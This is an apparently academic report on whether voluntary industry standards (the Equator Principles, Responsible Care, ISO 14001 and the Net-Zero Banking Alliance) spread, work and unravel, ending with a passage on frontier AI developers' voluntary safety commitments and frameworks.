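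The threshold model predicts that a firm will join under these conditions. Joining had become easier, because the bank had the procedures and could borrow experience from others, and the benefit had grown with the number of members. On the French banker's account, the bank could have joined for these reasons without anyone changing their mind about dams.

The loan data do not support O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer's stronger claim that banks which stayed out would have been excluded from deals. Eisenbach and colleagues found no evidence that syndicates shut out non-adopters, and about 700 lead arrangers in Contreras and colleagues' data did not sign. But the interviews show that some bankers believed they needed to sign to stay in the market. That belief could have been enough to persuade them even if it was exaggerated. It would have affected big international lenders, which regularly share loans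 with adopters, much more than banks that lend mostly at home.

Wright, who also interviewed bankers, thought that campaigning explained the timing, since the banks began to negotiate when public criticism of their projects was at its height. But he thought most banks signed as what he called a tactical concession to protect their reputations, and he found no evidence that they had internalized the norms. He thought a few were reaffirming an existing commitment to World Bank standards. On his account, the first two views can both be partly right, because people who believed in the norm created the pressure and banks that mostly did not believe in it responded.

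The more active members complained to O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer that certain banks were using the Principles as publicity, and some of these had no project finance business. A bank that makes no project loans cannot have joined to share the work of checking them or to keep its place in syndicates, and no borrower will ask it to bend the rules. It can use the name without changing how it lends, as the sceptics would expect. Only 10 to 15 members were taking an active part in 2007, and that year they decided that, to remain a member, a bank would have to report publicly on how it applied the Principles.

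## Whether firms that signed behaved differently

The annual reports of a bank that has signed the Equator Principles can show that it has procedures, but not that it lends differently. Finding that out requires knowing what the bank would have done if it had never signed. Researchers usually compare members with non-members instead, but this can mislead because firms choose whether to join. A useless standard will look effective if firms with good records tend to join, and a useful one may look harmful if firms with bad records do.

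The best measurements come from the American chemical industry, because the government there collects pollution figures from members and non-members alike.

### Responsible Care, a programme without an audit

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the conduct of careless ones. The main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made the programme a condition of membership.

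Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures but set no limits on pollution. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving a figure, so a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress each year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any by the time researchers first tested the programme.

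*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care cut their pollution faster than other firms. It used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which all but the smallest American plants report their releases of listed chemicals. The sample covered 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large companies that owned about a third of the plants.

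The register includes both food colouring and phosgene, which armies have used as a poison gas, so adding up pounds of chemicals would mean little. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how small a spill the law treats as an emergency. One pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally release that year:

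relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

Each firm's score was the average of its plants' results, after those results were put on a common scale. A positive score meant the firm was dirtier than its peers, and a drop in the score from one year to the next meant the firm had improved.

The firms in the programme in 1990 were dirtier, larger and better known than their peers. That fits the sceptics' warning that dirty firms gain most from a badge, although King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join later or that clean ones left.

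Members then improved more slowly than non-members, most visibly in total emissions. After 1990, the rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points a year, while the members' rate rose by only about 2. Nearly all of the acceleration therefore happened at firms outside Responsible Care, although the association could have presented the industry's overall fall in weighted emissions, by nearly half over the period, as a success for the program.

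King and Lenox were more confident that Responsible Care had not helped than that it had done harm. When they compared each firm only with itself over time, members' slower improvement relative to their peers could have been due to chance. But that method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They also suggested that the programme might have helped by drawing campaigners' attention to non-members. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate its benefits.

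### A second test of the same programme

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought King and Lenox's results were hard to interpret. One problem was that plants reported changes in output inconsistently. A plant whose production had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. The larger problem was that firms chose whether to join, which could have biased the comparison in either direction.

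Their own study covered 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of membership from the kind of firm that joins, they used facts about a firm's other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it is already doing some of the work, so all of Dow's plants become more likely to be in the programme. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly clean up a plant in Louisiana, so if the Louisiana plant then gets cleaner, membership is a plausible cause. The method assumes that Dow does not transfer the cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

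Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average reduction in pollution per employee that they could attribute to membership. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 per cent. Across all plants, the average for this measure was falling by about 6 per cent a year, so the increase offset more than a year of the usual decline.

The raw figures are much more favourable to the programme. Between 1990 and 2000, air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year at members' plants and by 2.6 per cent at the others. The result therefore depends heavily on the statistical adjustment used to make the two groups comparable. Still, two teams using different methods found no benefit, and it is unlikely that both would have missed a large one.

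### Adding an outside auditor

From 2005 the association required every member to obtain certification from an outside body. Because the firms and the programme otherwise stayed much the same, the change was a rare test of the effect of outside checking alone.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect from certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined accidents over the same years at 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms. It found no significant average effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

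One likely reason is that the codes required procedures. If a rule requires a plant to have a plan for reducing waste, an honest auditor can certify a plant that has one but still releases as much waste as before.

The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 plants undergo third-party checks. It also reports that members have cut their greenhouse gas emissions intensity by 14 per cent since 2017, and their sulphur oxide intensity by 39 per cent. These figures may well be accurate, but without a comparison with other firms they don't show that the programme caused the cuts. Firms outside the programme were also cutting their emissions in the 1990s.

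ISO 14001, which many exporters adopted to please foreign customers, has a more encouraging record. It has always offered outside certification, but the auditor checks a site's management system. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limits on emissions. In 2005 Potoski and Prakash reported that, among more than 3,000 American plants, certified plants complied better with clean air law than similar uncertified ones. In a companion study they found that certified plants also reduced their emissions more.

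These results may be consistent with those from Responsible Care. Potoski and Prakash measured the effect of the whole standard, while the studies of certification measured what an auditor added to a programme that firms had already joined. The incentives also differed. A supplier that loses its ISO certificate may lose a customer who insists on one, and a plant that breaks clean air law can face a government inspector whatever its auditor finds. But plants choose whether to seek a certificate, and well-run plants are probably more eager to do so. Statistical controls may not fully correct for this.

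### How a bank's promise becomes the borrower's duty

Unlike the chemical industry's programme, the Equator Principles use covenants in the loan contract, which oblige the borrower to the bank to meet the standards that the bank has publicly promised to uphold.

*Do Lenders Make Effective Regulators?* (Sarro 2012) sets out the main terms in the draft of the 2013 revision. The borrower promises to carry out its plans for the project, obey the host country's environmental and social laws, and report on its compliance at least once a year. Borrowers also generally guarantee that the information they have given the lender is true in all important respects.

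When a signatory arranges the loan, these terms can apply to all the money the syndicate lends. Wright cites claims that some arrangers that haven't signed the Principles also include these terms, to attract signatories to the syndicate.

Suppose a mining company in Peru moves a village before building the new houses it promised. According to Sarro, the bank would first explain what the company must do and urge it to comply. If that failed, the bank could warn the company of the consequences, then demand tighter controls or a higher interest rate, or negotiate its exit from the loan. As a last resort, it could declare the loan in default and sue for its money.

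The early steps work only if the company believes the banks might take the last one and declare a default. Suppose the banks have paid out $300 million, and the half-built mine would sell for $100 million. Declaring a default could cost them $200 million. If they overlook the missing houses and the mine opens, they will probably get their money back with interest. The company can do the same sum, so it has little reason to fear a default.

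A bank has more power before it pays out any money, because if it walks away then, it loses only the work already done and the profit it expected. Sarro pointed out that even this profit can be hard to give up when it will probably go to a less scrupulous competitor. According to Wright, banks often join a project after the sponsor has settled its location, size and technology, when the changes that would help villagers most are already expensive.

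By September 2012, more than nine years after the launch, no signatory had declared a default over a breach of the Principles. Sarro found only a handful of cases in which a bank had withdrawn from a project after apparent breaches. The covenants may still have had an effect, since the threat of default could have deterred breaches or led borrowers to fix them quietly. But the contracts are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular loan's covenants worked or the bank ignored them.

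### A dam in Laos and a pulp mill in Uruguay

Sarro examined two disputed projects with longer public records than most. In 2008 BNP Paribas, ANZ and KBC, all signatories, joined a Thai state bank in lending $187.5 million to expand the Theun-Hinboun hydropower scheme in Laos. The developer's consultants estimated that the new reservoir would displace about 4,200 people and that the project would affect more than 55,000 in all.

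The consultants' reports should have worried the lenders. The reports relied entirely on other organisations' investigations, including those of a firm that the developer had dismissed for reasons still in dispute. They never mentioned the Equator Principles or IFC's Performance Standards, which the project had to meet. They also didn't explain how the developer would meet the stricter rules on consulting Indigenous peoples, although many of the ethnic minorities in the area probably qualified for them.

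The banks had a warning in the paperwork, as the Principles intend, but lent the money without requiring new reports. In 2009 they sent a technical adviser to inspect the site. The adviser concluded that the project complied, though campaigners doubted it. Sarro did not try to settle that dispute, but thought the banks had known enough in 2008 to ask more questions.

The other project was the Botnia pulp mill, a $1.2 billion plant on the Uruguayan bank of the river that separates Uruguay from Argentina. ING was advising on the finance and arranging a loan. In 2005 an Argentine campaign group, CEDHA, complained to ING under the Equator Principles and to IFC's ombudsman, which investigates whether IFC has followed its own policies. CEDHA said Botnia had assessed the risks to Uruguay but not to Argentina, and had consulted people on only one side of the river.

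The ombudsman agreed in February 2006 that the company's disclosure and consultation had fallen short. In April, ING announced that it was leaving the project and said the alleged breach had not influenced its decision. A Botnia official blamed the bad publicity, while Wright reports that ING thought the project did not comply. IFC commissioned a wider study, which found the risks manageable on both sides of the river, and decided to lend. Calyon, a subsidiary of the signatory Crédit Agricole, then joined the financing. According to Wright, the bank argued that its loan was not strictly project finance, so the Principles did not formally apply.

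One signatory, ING, had left, and another, Calyon, had taken up the financing. Campaigners had feared the same outcome when they asked ABN Amro not to sell its share of the loan to the mine in New Guinea. This time, though, the project had received a fuller assessment before the second bank joined. Sarro noted that the Principles themselves had little to do with this. ING seemed to be responding to the ombudsman, and Calyon to IFC.

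### What changed inside the banks

The banks' own procedures changed most clearly. According to Wright, most signatories had less systematic policies before the Principles existed, and many later wrote the rules into their credit and auditing procedures and trained their staff. The Arab African International Bank hired a consultant to check its existing projects and rewrote its policies. Barclays said that in 2006 it had applied the "spirit" of the Principles to 268 deals that the rules did not cover. O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer found that environmental and social risk became part of credit analysis in project finance between 2003 and 2008, and that pressure from campaigners had led banks to report more about it.

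The Principles probably did not cause all of this. Many early signatories already met most of the requirements, so signing changed little for them. Others did not try to change. *Banking on Responsibility*, a 2005 survey of the first 28 signatories by the law firm Freshfields, sorted them into four groups. Those in the last group had done little more than announce on their websites that they had joined.

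For *Global Banks as Global Sustainability Regulators?* (2011), John Conley and Cynthia Williams interviewed project finance professionals, who said that banks had adopted the Principles partly because they wanted to "be a good citizen" and because senior "internal champions" kept pressing for it. Sarro used this evidence to argue that banks have real reasons to write meaningful standards. The interviews are weaker evidence of whether banks follow those standards, since some bankers may ignore a policy that their colleagues are proud of.

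Wright concluded that environmental assessment and public consultation had become routine for large projects, but that banks and campaigners continued to disagree about their quality. The rules also allowed banks to disagree in good faith. Two German signatories, HVB and Dresdner Bank, reportedly reached opposite conclusions about whether the same African mine complied. In a review of the Principles, some signatories said such inconsistency frustrated them and worried that the standard was "diminishing in brand value".

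Banks could also fund a project indirectly through general corporate loans, which the rules did not cover. Wright estimated that the rules left out about 90 per cent of most commercial banks' corporate lending. Several signatories made general loans to Gazprom, the Russian gas company, which in 2007 took over Sakhalin II, an oil and gas project that campaigners had fought for years because it threatened fisheries and endangered whales. Nobody outside the banks could show that they lent this way to avoid the rules, but the money still helped Gazprom buy the project. The 2013 revision still did not cover such loans.

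None of this evidence measures what happened to rivers, forests or villages. Contreras and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no study had yet shown an effect of the Principles on sustainable development. Amiram and colleagues found that early signatories charged lower interest after they joined, which suggests that the loans were safer but does not show that the projects did less damage. Greep's investigation for BankTrack found poor consultation at several projects, but it had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether projects without signatory funding were worse.

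A proper test would compare similar dams or mines, some financed by signatories and some not, and measure forest loss around each project or the income of the families it displaced. That would be difficult, because signatories have financed most large projects, and the rest probably differ in other ways, such as which government backs them. Chemical plants were much easier to study, since every large plant had to report its emissions whether or not its owner had joined a voluntary program. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

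### Checks that someone can act on

An example from nuclear power suggests that the weaker programmes lacked the backing of a regulator. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, a political scientist whose work King and Lenox discuss, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could pass its findings to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet". The institute had done so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

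King and Lenox concluded that voluntary standards may need "informed outsiders" who can both examine members' conduct and penalize them. Their comparison with the nuclear industry has limits, because there were few nuclear operators and regulation had reduced competition between them. A nuclear company could spend more on safety without fearing, as a project lender must, that it would lose customers to a careless rival.

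Still, the comparison helps explain why certification did so little for Responsible Care. The auditors were outsiders, but they checked procedures rather than results. ISO 14001 has the same weakness, though customers could at least punish a supplier for losing its certificate. Under the Equator Principles, the loan contract adds a real penalty, but only the lender can impose it, not the villagers who would benefit, and the lender usually loses money by doing so.

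The law may be starting to give outsiders a way to challenge what firms report. After the 2020 revision, the *Law Gazette* described legal challenges as a growing threat to firms that had reported falsely on their social and environmental standards. A bank may be safe from a lawsuit if it only breaks a voluntary promise, but its legal risk is greater if it falsely reports having kept it.

Sarro, and later Greep, wanted the Principles to have their own complaints body. Sarro thought it could help even if it only gave advice. The Botnia case offers some support for that view. IFC's ombudsman had no power over ING, but the bank left the project within two months of the ombudsman's audit.

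## What happened when the pressure on banks reversed

For twenty years, nearly everyone who pressed banks about the Equator Principles wanted them to promise more. In the early 2020s, Republican politicians in the United States began to object to banks' environmental commitments. They accused banks in environmental groups of boycotting oil and gas companies, and suggested that competitors who made such commitments together might be breaking antitrust law. Banks that had joined these groups partly to quieten their critics now faced pressure to leave.

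### Four departures in early 2024

On 5 March 2024 the Equator Principles website showed that JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo were no longer signatories, as Jessop, Binnie and Kerber (2024) reported for Reuters. Citi had helped to draft the Principles. BankTrack's director called the departure "sudden, quiet and coordinated" in Sierra Club's *Big 4 US Banks Abandon Standards to Protect Environment and Communities*, which collected campaigners' reactions.

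The four American banks could have decided to leave without coordinating, because they faced the same deadline and the same hostile politicians. When a company replaced the association on 1 January, members had to become signatories if they wanted to stay. Until then, a bank could remain a member by carrying on as before, but the change gave each bank a reason to reconsider its commitment. FMO (2024), the Dutch development bank, announced its own exit on 2 January and called the change "a logical moment" to reassess.

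The association had been preparing the restructuring since at least 2022, when it described the change in the Equator Principles activity report as a response to growth. Citi and Wells Fargo cited the restructuring as their reason for leaving, and Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* also linked the exits to the new governance and signatory rules. But the restructuring can't be the whole explanation, because well over a hundred institutions went through it and stayed.

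The other two banks' statements fit the political explanation better. JPMorgan told Reuters that it was "never bound by third-party dictates or approvals", and Bank of America referred to its "ability to make independent risk decisions". Either statement would help rebut an accusation of collusion. But none of the four banks publicly gave politics as its reason.

FMO gave other reasons for leaving. It said European and national law increasingly covered the same issues as the voluntary commitments, and it wanted to align its rules with those of other European development banks. Some banks may therefore leave a standard because the law now covers much of what it did.

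The list of signatories shrank only modestly, from 138 to 126 between the 2024 departures and June 2026, by BankTrack's count. According to Net Zero Investor's *Nordea exits environmental project finance network*, ten institutions left voluntarily in 2024, up from five the year before. Nordea, the largest Nordic bank and a signatory since 2007, left in April 2026. Taiwan's Bank of Kaohsiung had left earlier that year, about a year after signing.

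New members kept joining the Equator Principles, which announced three in 2024: BNDE, Davivienda and Banco de Bogotá. Besides the Bank of Kaohsiung, it gained Commerzbank, Garanti BBVA and the French export insurer Bpifrance Assurance Export in 2025, and Sweden's EKN in September 2026. None of the eight is American. The damage was also greater than a loss of twelve members out of 138 would imply, because a few of the departing banks were among the largest in the world.

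### What the four banks kept

All four banks told Reuters that the Principles would continue to inform their work. Citi's promise is the easiest to check, because its *Environmental and Social Policy Framework* (2025) sets out its project rules in detail. Citi no longer lists the Principles among the standards it has adopted, joined or endorsed. But it still sorts projects into categories A, B and C, in almost the same words as the Principles. Independent experts still review every category A project loan, action plans become binding covenants, and Citi measures projects outside the OECD against IFC's standards.

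Mexico, Colombia and Turkey belong to the OECD but are not designated countries under the Principles, so signatories must apply IFC's standards there. Citi requires those standards outside the OECD and compliance with national law in high-income OECD countries. It is therefore unclear from Citi's wording which requirement applies in these three countries. This may just be loose drafting, and it may predate Citi's exit.

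JPMorgan's record is mixed. When JPMorgan Chase was a member, its *Environmental and Social Policy Framework* listed the Principles among those the bank "adheres to". Its more recent human rights statement (JPMorganChase, 2026) does not mention them, and promises to consider IFC's standards on Indigenous peoples "where relevant and as appropriate". The two documents have different purposes, so the omission proves little. The newer one also goes further in one respect, because it says the bank may require a client to address Indigenous peoples' consent before the bank makes a general corporate loan, a type of loan the Principles do not cover.

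Some of the tightening came after JPMorgan had left. In *JPMorgan Chase quietly adds restrictions to fossil fuel financing in the Amazon*, Stand.earth credited the bank with new limits on oil and gas finance in the region, and with a better policy on Indigenous rights after two groups of investors lobbied for one, but objected that the policy did not recognise a right to say no. Stand.earth's climate finance director had condemned the bank's exit in 2024, so the group had little reason to flatter JPMorgan.

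Wells Fargo's *Environmental and Social Impact Management Framework* had presented the bank's 2005 adoption of the Equator Principles as support for best practice. When the bank left, it gave itself more discretion, telling Reuters that it would consider the Principles "where we deem appropriate".

Bank of America had already begun to loosen its policies. The Sierra Club (2024) reported in February that the bank had replaced its refusal to directly finance new coal mines, coal power stations and Arctic drilling with "enhanced due diligence" and review by senior staff. The Principles never banned coal or Arctic drilling, so the bank could have made this change as a member. The rollback is therefore better evidence of the political climate than of the effect of leaving the Principles.

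Outsiders also lost a source of information when Bank of America left, because the bank no longer has to publish figures like those in its last reports. According to the Equator Principles' *Bank of America Corporation (2023)*, the bank closed 31 project finance deals that year, including two in category A and four that had no independent review. All 31 were in designated countries, where national law was the main test anyway, so leaving probably made little difference to the formal standards for that kind of deal.

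There is no good evidence on whether the four banks changed how they lend to projects after leaving. Their publications since then describe policies, and a bank can keep a policy but apply it less strictly. JPMorgan states that its human rights statement can change without notice and creates no legal obligations. The Principles also created no legal obligations that villagers could enforce, but a signatory could not rewrite them alone.

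### The rise and end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance asked more of its members than the Principles did and lasted only four years. The UN Environment Programme's Finance Initiative launched it in 2021, before the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow. Members promised to bring their lending, investment and capital markets business into line with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. This commitment covered far more of a bank's business than project loans.

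The Alliance grew much faster than the Principles, which took two decades to reach about 140 members. AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that the Alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, and Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025) puts their share of global banking assets at more than 40 per cent. Based on its membership in 2023, a theorist might well have called the Alliance's growth a norm cascade.

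After Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, the six largest American banks left the Net Zero Banking Alliance within about a month of one another. Goldman Sachs left first, in December, followed by Wells Fargo, Citi and Bank of America. Morgan Stanley left on 2 January 2025 and JPMorgan a few days later. GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance* found only three American members remaining, all small. The six banks said they still intended to reach net zero by 2050.

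Toronto-Dominion, Bank of Montreal, Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce and National Bank of Canada followed on 17 January, according to Insurance Journal's *Four Canadian Banks Quit Climate Group as Exodus Begun by Wall Street* (2025). They also said their climate targets remained in place. More large banks left during the year.

On 27 August 2025 the Alliance's steering group asked the remaining members to vote on replacing the membership organisation with a set of guidance (UNEP FI, 2025). On 3 October the Alliance announced that, as a result of the vote, it would cease operations immediately. Its guidance on setting climate targets stayed available for any bank to use as a reference (Insurance Journal, 2025). Members also gave a mandate to explore, over the next six to twelve months, how the work might continue (ESG Dive, 2025).

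### Threats from outside and concessions from within

Antitrust law worries banks in such groups because it restricts agreements between competitors. Ten lenders that each decide coal is a bad risk are still competing, but if they agree to stop lending to coal companies, a prosecutor may call it a boycott. That accusation is awkward for any standard meant to hold competing lenders to the same rules.

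The Principles are easier to defend, because each signatory decides for itself whether to lend. Members of the Alliance set targets for the emissions they financed, which looks more like an agreement to lend less to particular industries. Neither group required a joint boycott, but responding to an accusation costs a bank legal fees even if the accusation would fail in court.

The banks also faced a more immediate threat under state law. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton was reviewing four of the six under Senate Bill 13 for allegedly boycotting the oil and gas industries. Hours after JPMorgan left the Alliance, Paxton's office announced that it would close all four reviews. GTR noted that none of the banks had given an official reason for leaving, but other banks could infer from the timing that leaving might help them end or avoid such reviews.

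The Alliance also tried to keep its members by asking less of them. In 2022 several American banks, including JPMorgan and Bank of America, reportedly threatened to quit over stricter enforcement of targets. The Alliance then said it would impose no additional requirements. That year its umbrella body, the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, stopped requiring members to join the UN's Race to Zero campaign, which wanted them to phase out finance for new fossil fuel projects that lacked carbon capture. The concessions may have helped, since the American banks stayed for two more years.

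But the Alliance was also trying to keep banks that wanted strict rules, and looser rules made membership less valuable to them. BusinessLIVE's *UN-backed bank group seeks to avoid departures with new climate guidelines* (2024) reported that Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending, had warned in 2023 that it might reconsider its membership if new guidelines were too weak.

In April 2025 the Net-Zero Banking Alliance loosened its guidance again, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025), and six months later it closed. By then the rules were probably a small part of what membership cost. Suppose a large American bank expects to lose $20 million a year in legal fees and public business if it stays, and to spend $2 million on its climate targets. Abolishing every rule would save the bank only the $2 million, because its critics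 objected to its being a member at all.

The umbrella body also made it easier for banks to leave the banking alliance. At the turn of 2025, it stopped requiring participants to belong to one of its eight alliances, so a bank could quit and still take part in the wider group, as Citi said it would do.

### What remained by October 2026

A year after the Alliance closed, the Transition Pathway Initiative Centre at the London School of Economics published its fourth annual review of large banks, *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026). The review used 72 indicators to assess the plans of 36 banks. It separately checked which industries each bank had set emissions targets for and whether those targets matched low-carbon benchmarks.

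The centre found that the banks had reduced their ambition overall in the past three years, and some had cancelled commitments, targets or policies. Target-setting for particular industries peaked in 2022 and 2023, then fell sharply. In 2026, none of the banks the centre had assessed throughout the past three years set a new target for 2030.

That last finding is less damning than the cancellations, because a bank that already has targets for its main industries has fewer left to set, and a 2030 target set in 2026 leaves little time to act. Most of the banks still had targets for cars, electricity, oil and gas, and steel, though few had any for chemicals, food or metallurgical coal.

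The Alliance's collapse may not have caused the retreat, because target-setting had begun to fall before Goldman Sachs left in December 2024. Political pressure could have led banks both to weaken their policies and to leave the Alliance, or banks that had already lost interest in new targets may have found it easy to leave.

Banks' concern about climate as a financial risk lasted better than their promises. Thirty of the 36 banks called it a key risk, but only seven, all European, disclosed the accounting assumptions they used to measure it. Algirdas Brochard, who co-wrote the review, said in Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026) that the missing disclosures limited what investors and policymakers could assess. The review covers climate policy, so it offers no evidence on whether banks still require mining companies to consult villagers.

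### The threshold example in reverse

The threshold model that explains joining can also explain leaving. A bank's threshold is the minimum number of other banks that must stay for it to stay too. If ten member banks have thresholds from 0 to 9, all ten stay, because each has nine fellow members.

Suppose an investigation makes membership less attractive to the least keen bank and raises its threshold from 9 to 10 fellow members. It has only nine, so it leaves. The other nine banks now have eight fellow members each, which is enough even for the bank with a threshold of 8, so no other bank leaves.

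Now suppose all ten thresholds rise by one, so that they run from 1 to 10. The bank that needs ten others has only nine, so it leaves. The bank that needs nine then has only eight, so it leaves too. This continues until only one bank is left, which needs one other member and has none. With the earlier figures for joining, the group would collapse if the yearly cost of membership rose from $1 million to $1.1 million for every bank.

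The number of banks that leave also depends on which one is forced out first. If politicians force out the keenest bank, whose threshold is 0, the other nine have thresholds from 1 to 9 and only eight fellow members each. The bank at 9 leaves, then the bank at 8, and so on until none remain. In general, forcing out the bank with threshold *k* leaves *k* members, because every less keen bank also leaves.

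Citi was one of the banks most eager to adopt the Equator Principles in 2003. If the signatories' decisions had depended on one another as closely as they do among these ten, Citi's departure should have led many others to leave. Most stayed, probably for reasons that did not depend on the American banks, such as partnerships with European lenders or the low cost of keeping procedures they already had.

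The Alliance looks more like the group in which every threshold rose, but that doesn't establish that one exit caused the next. Toronto-Dominion and Bank of Montreal have large businesses in the United States, so American politics could have pushed them out directly. The research on why banks joined faced the same difficulty. The model also leaves out how the Alliance ended, which was by a vote of the remaining members.

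### Retreat and the norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle of norms has no stage for retreat, but later theorists added one. McKeown (2009), in *Norm Regress*, studied how American officials weakened the norm against torture after 2001, and called them norm revisionists, people who campaign against an established norm much as norm entrepreneurs campaign for a new one. Panke and Petersohn (2012), in *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes*, argued that if some states break a norm and nobody punishes them, others may follow, so that violations spread the way adoption did.

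Republican politicians fit the description of norm revisionists well. They could act through attorneys general's offices and state legislatures, and they deliberately described banks' promises about lending as a boycott of law-abiding companies.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2020) argued in *Things We Lost in the Fire* that disputes over whether a norm is valid weaken it more than disputes over how to apply it. The four banks that left the Equator Principles did not dispute that lenders should examine the harm a project might do. They objected, if anything, to outsiders having a say in how they did it. They also felt the need to explain themselves, which Finnemore and Sikkink treated as a sign that a norm still exists. Banks that cancelled their climate targets, by contrast, came closer to rejecting the norm.

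Adding a stage for retreat makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, since it is now consistent with both growing and shrinking membership. The claim about internalization is easier to test, because if bankers had come to take the Principles for granted, they should keep following them after their employer leaves.

Nordea said that outside commitments had set the standard for banks in 2007, but that environmental and social risks were now "fully embedded" in its own credit processes. FMO said it would keep applying IFC's standards to higher-risk deals, including corporate loans as well as project finance. If both banks do as they say, they are still following the norm without being members, as the theory predicts.

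But a bank that intended to relax its checks could make the same announcement. Leaving also frees it from the moral entrapment that Haack and colleagues described, because critics can no longer hold it to the text it signed. In December 2025, according to BankTrack, campaigners submitted their first formal complaint under the Principles, against the Japanese bank MUFG and other possible lenders to a gas project in Papua New Guinea. They would have a weaker case against a bank that had promised only to be "informed by" the rules.

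Citi's explanation for keeping IFC's standards supports two of the three views. Citi calls the standards "widely recognized and accepted market standards", which is how people describe a norm they have stopped arguing about. It also says they reduce its credit risk and support liquidity, presumably because other lenders are more willing to buy part of a loan that meets them. Checks that cost this little would probably survive under either view. A project that offered a very large fee but failed the standards would be a better test, but the public would probably never hear about it if Citi turned one down.

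## How far frontier AI safety commitments can be expected to spread

AI developers began to make joint safety commitments twenty years after the first banks signed the Equator Principles. In July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to voluntary measures. These included testing the security of models before release, sharing information about risks and investing in cybersecurity, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).

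Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in 2024. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes how all three developers name in advance the capabilities that would make a model too dangerous without further safeguards. Each developer promises to add those safeguards if a model reaches these capabilities, and to stop if the safeguards are not enough.

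In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government stressed that the signatories included companies from the United States, China and the Middle East. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

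Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve of them had published a framework by December 2025, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, last updated *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR did not count the other two among the twelve because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices.

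More than half of the developers with frameworks announced them in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford reported from the Paris summit that Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had just released new frameworks. So five of the twelve frameworks appeared around a single deadline, which explains their timing at least as well as imitation does. Later counts will be even harder to interpret, because California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026.

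### Theories of self-regulation applied to AI

Most writers who have applied theory to these commitments have drawn on research about self-regulation, and have asked more often whether commitments work than how they spread. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield treated safety as a collective action problem, in which all developers would be better off if everyone took more care, but each is tempted to take less. They compared Responsible Care with the nuclear operators' institute and, like King and Lenox, thought the institute may have done better because a regulator backed it.

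*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) modelled AI development as a race between developers who choose whether to enter a binding agreement to act safely. Peers or an institution punish those who break the agreement. In this model, punishing only broken promises gave good results in every scenario of a short race, while punishing all risk-taking sometimes left society worse off. The Seoul commitments contain no punishment for breaking them, so that result offers them little support.

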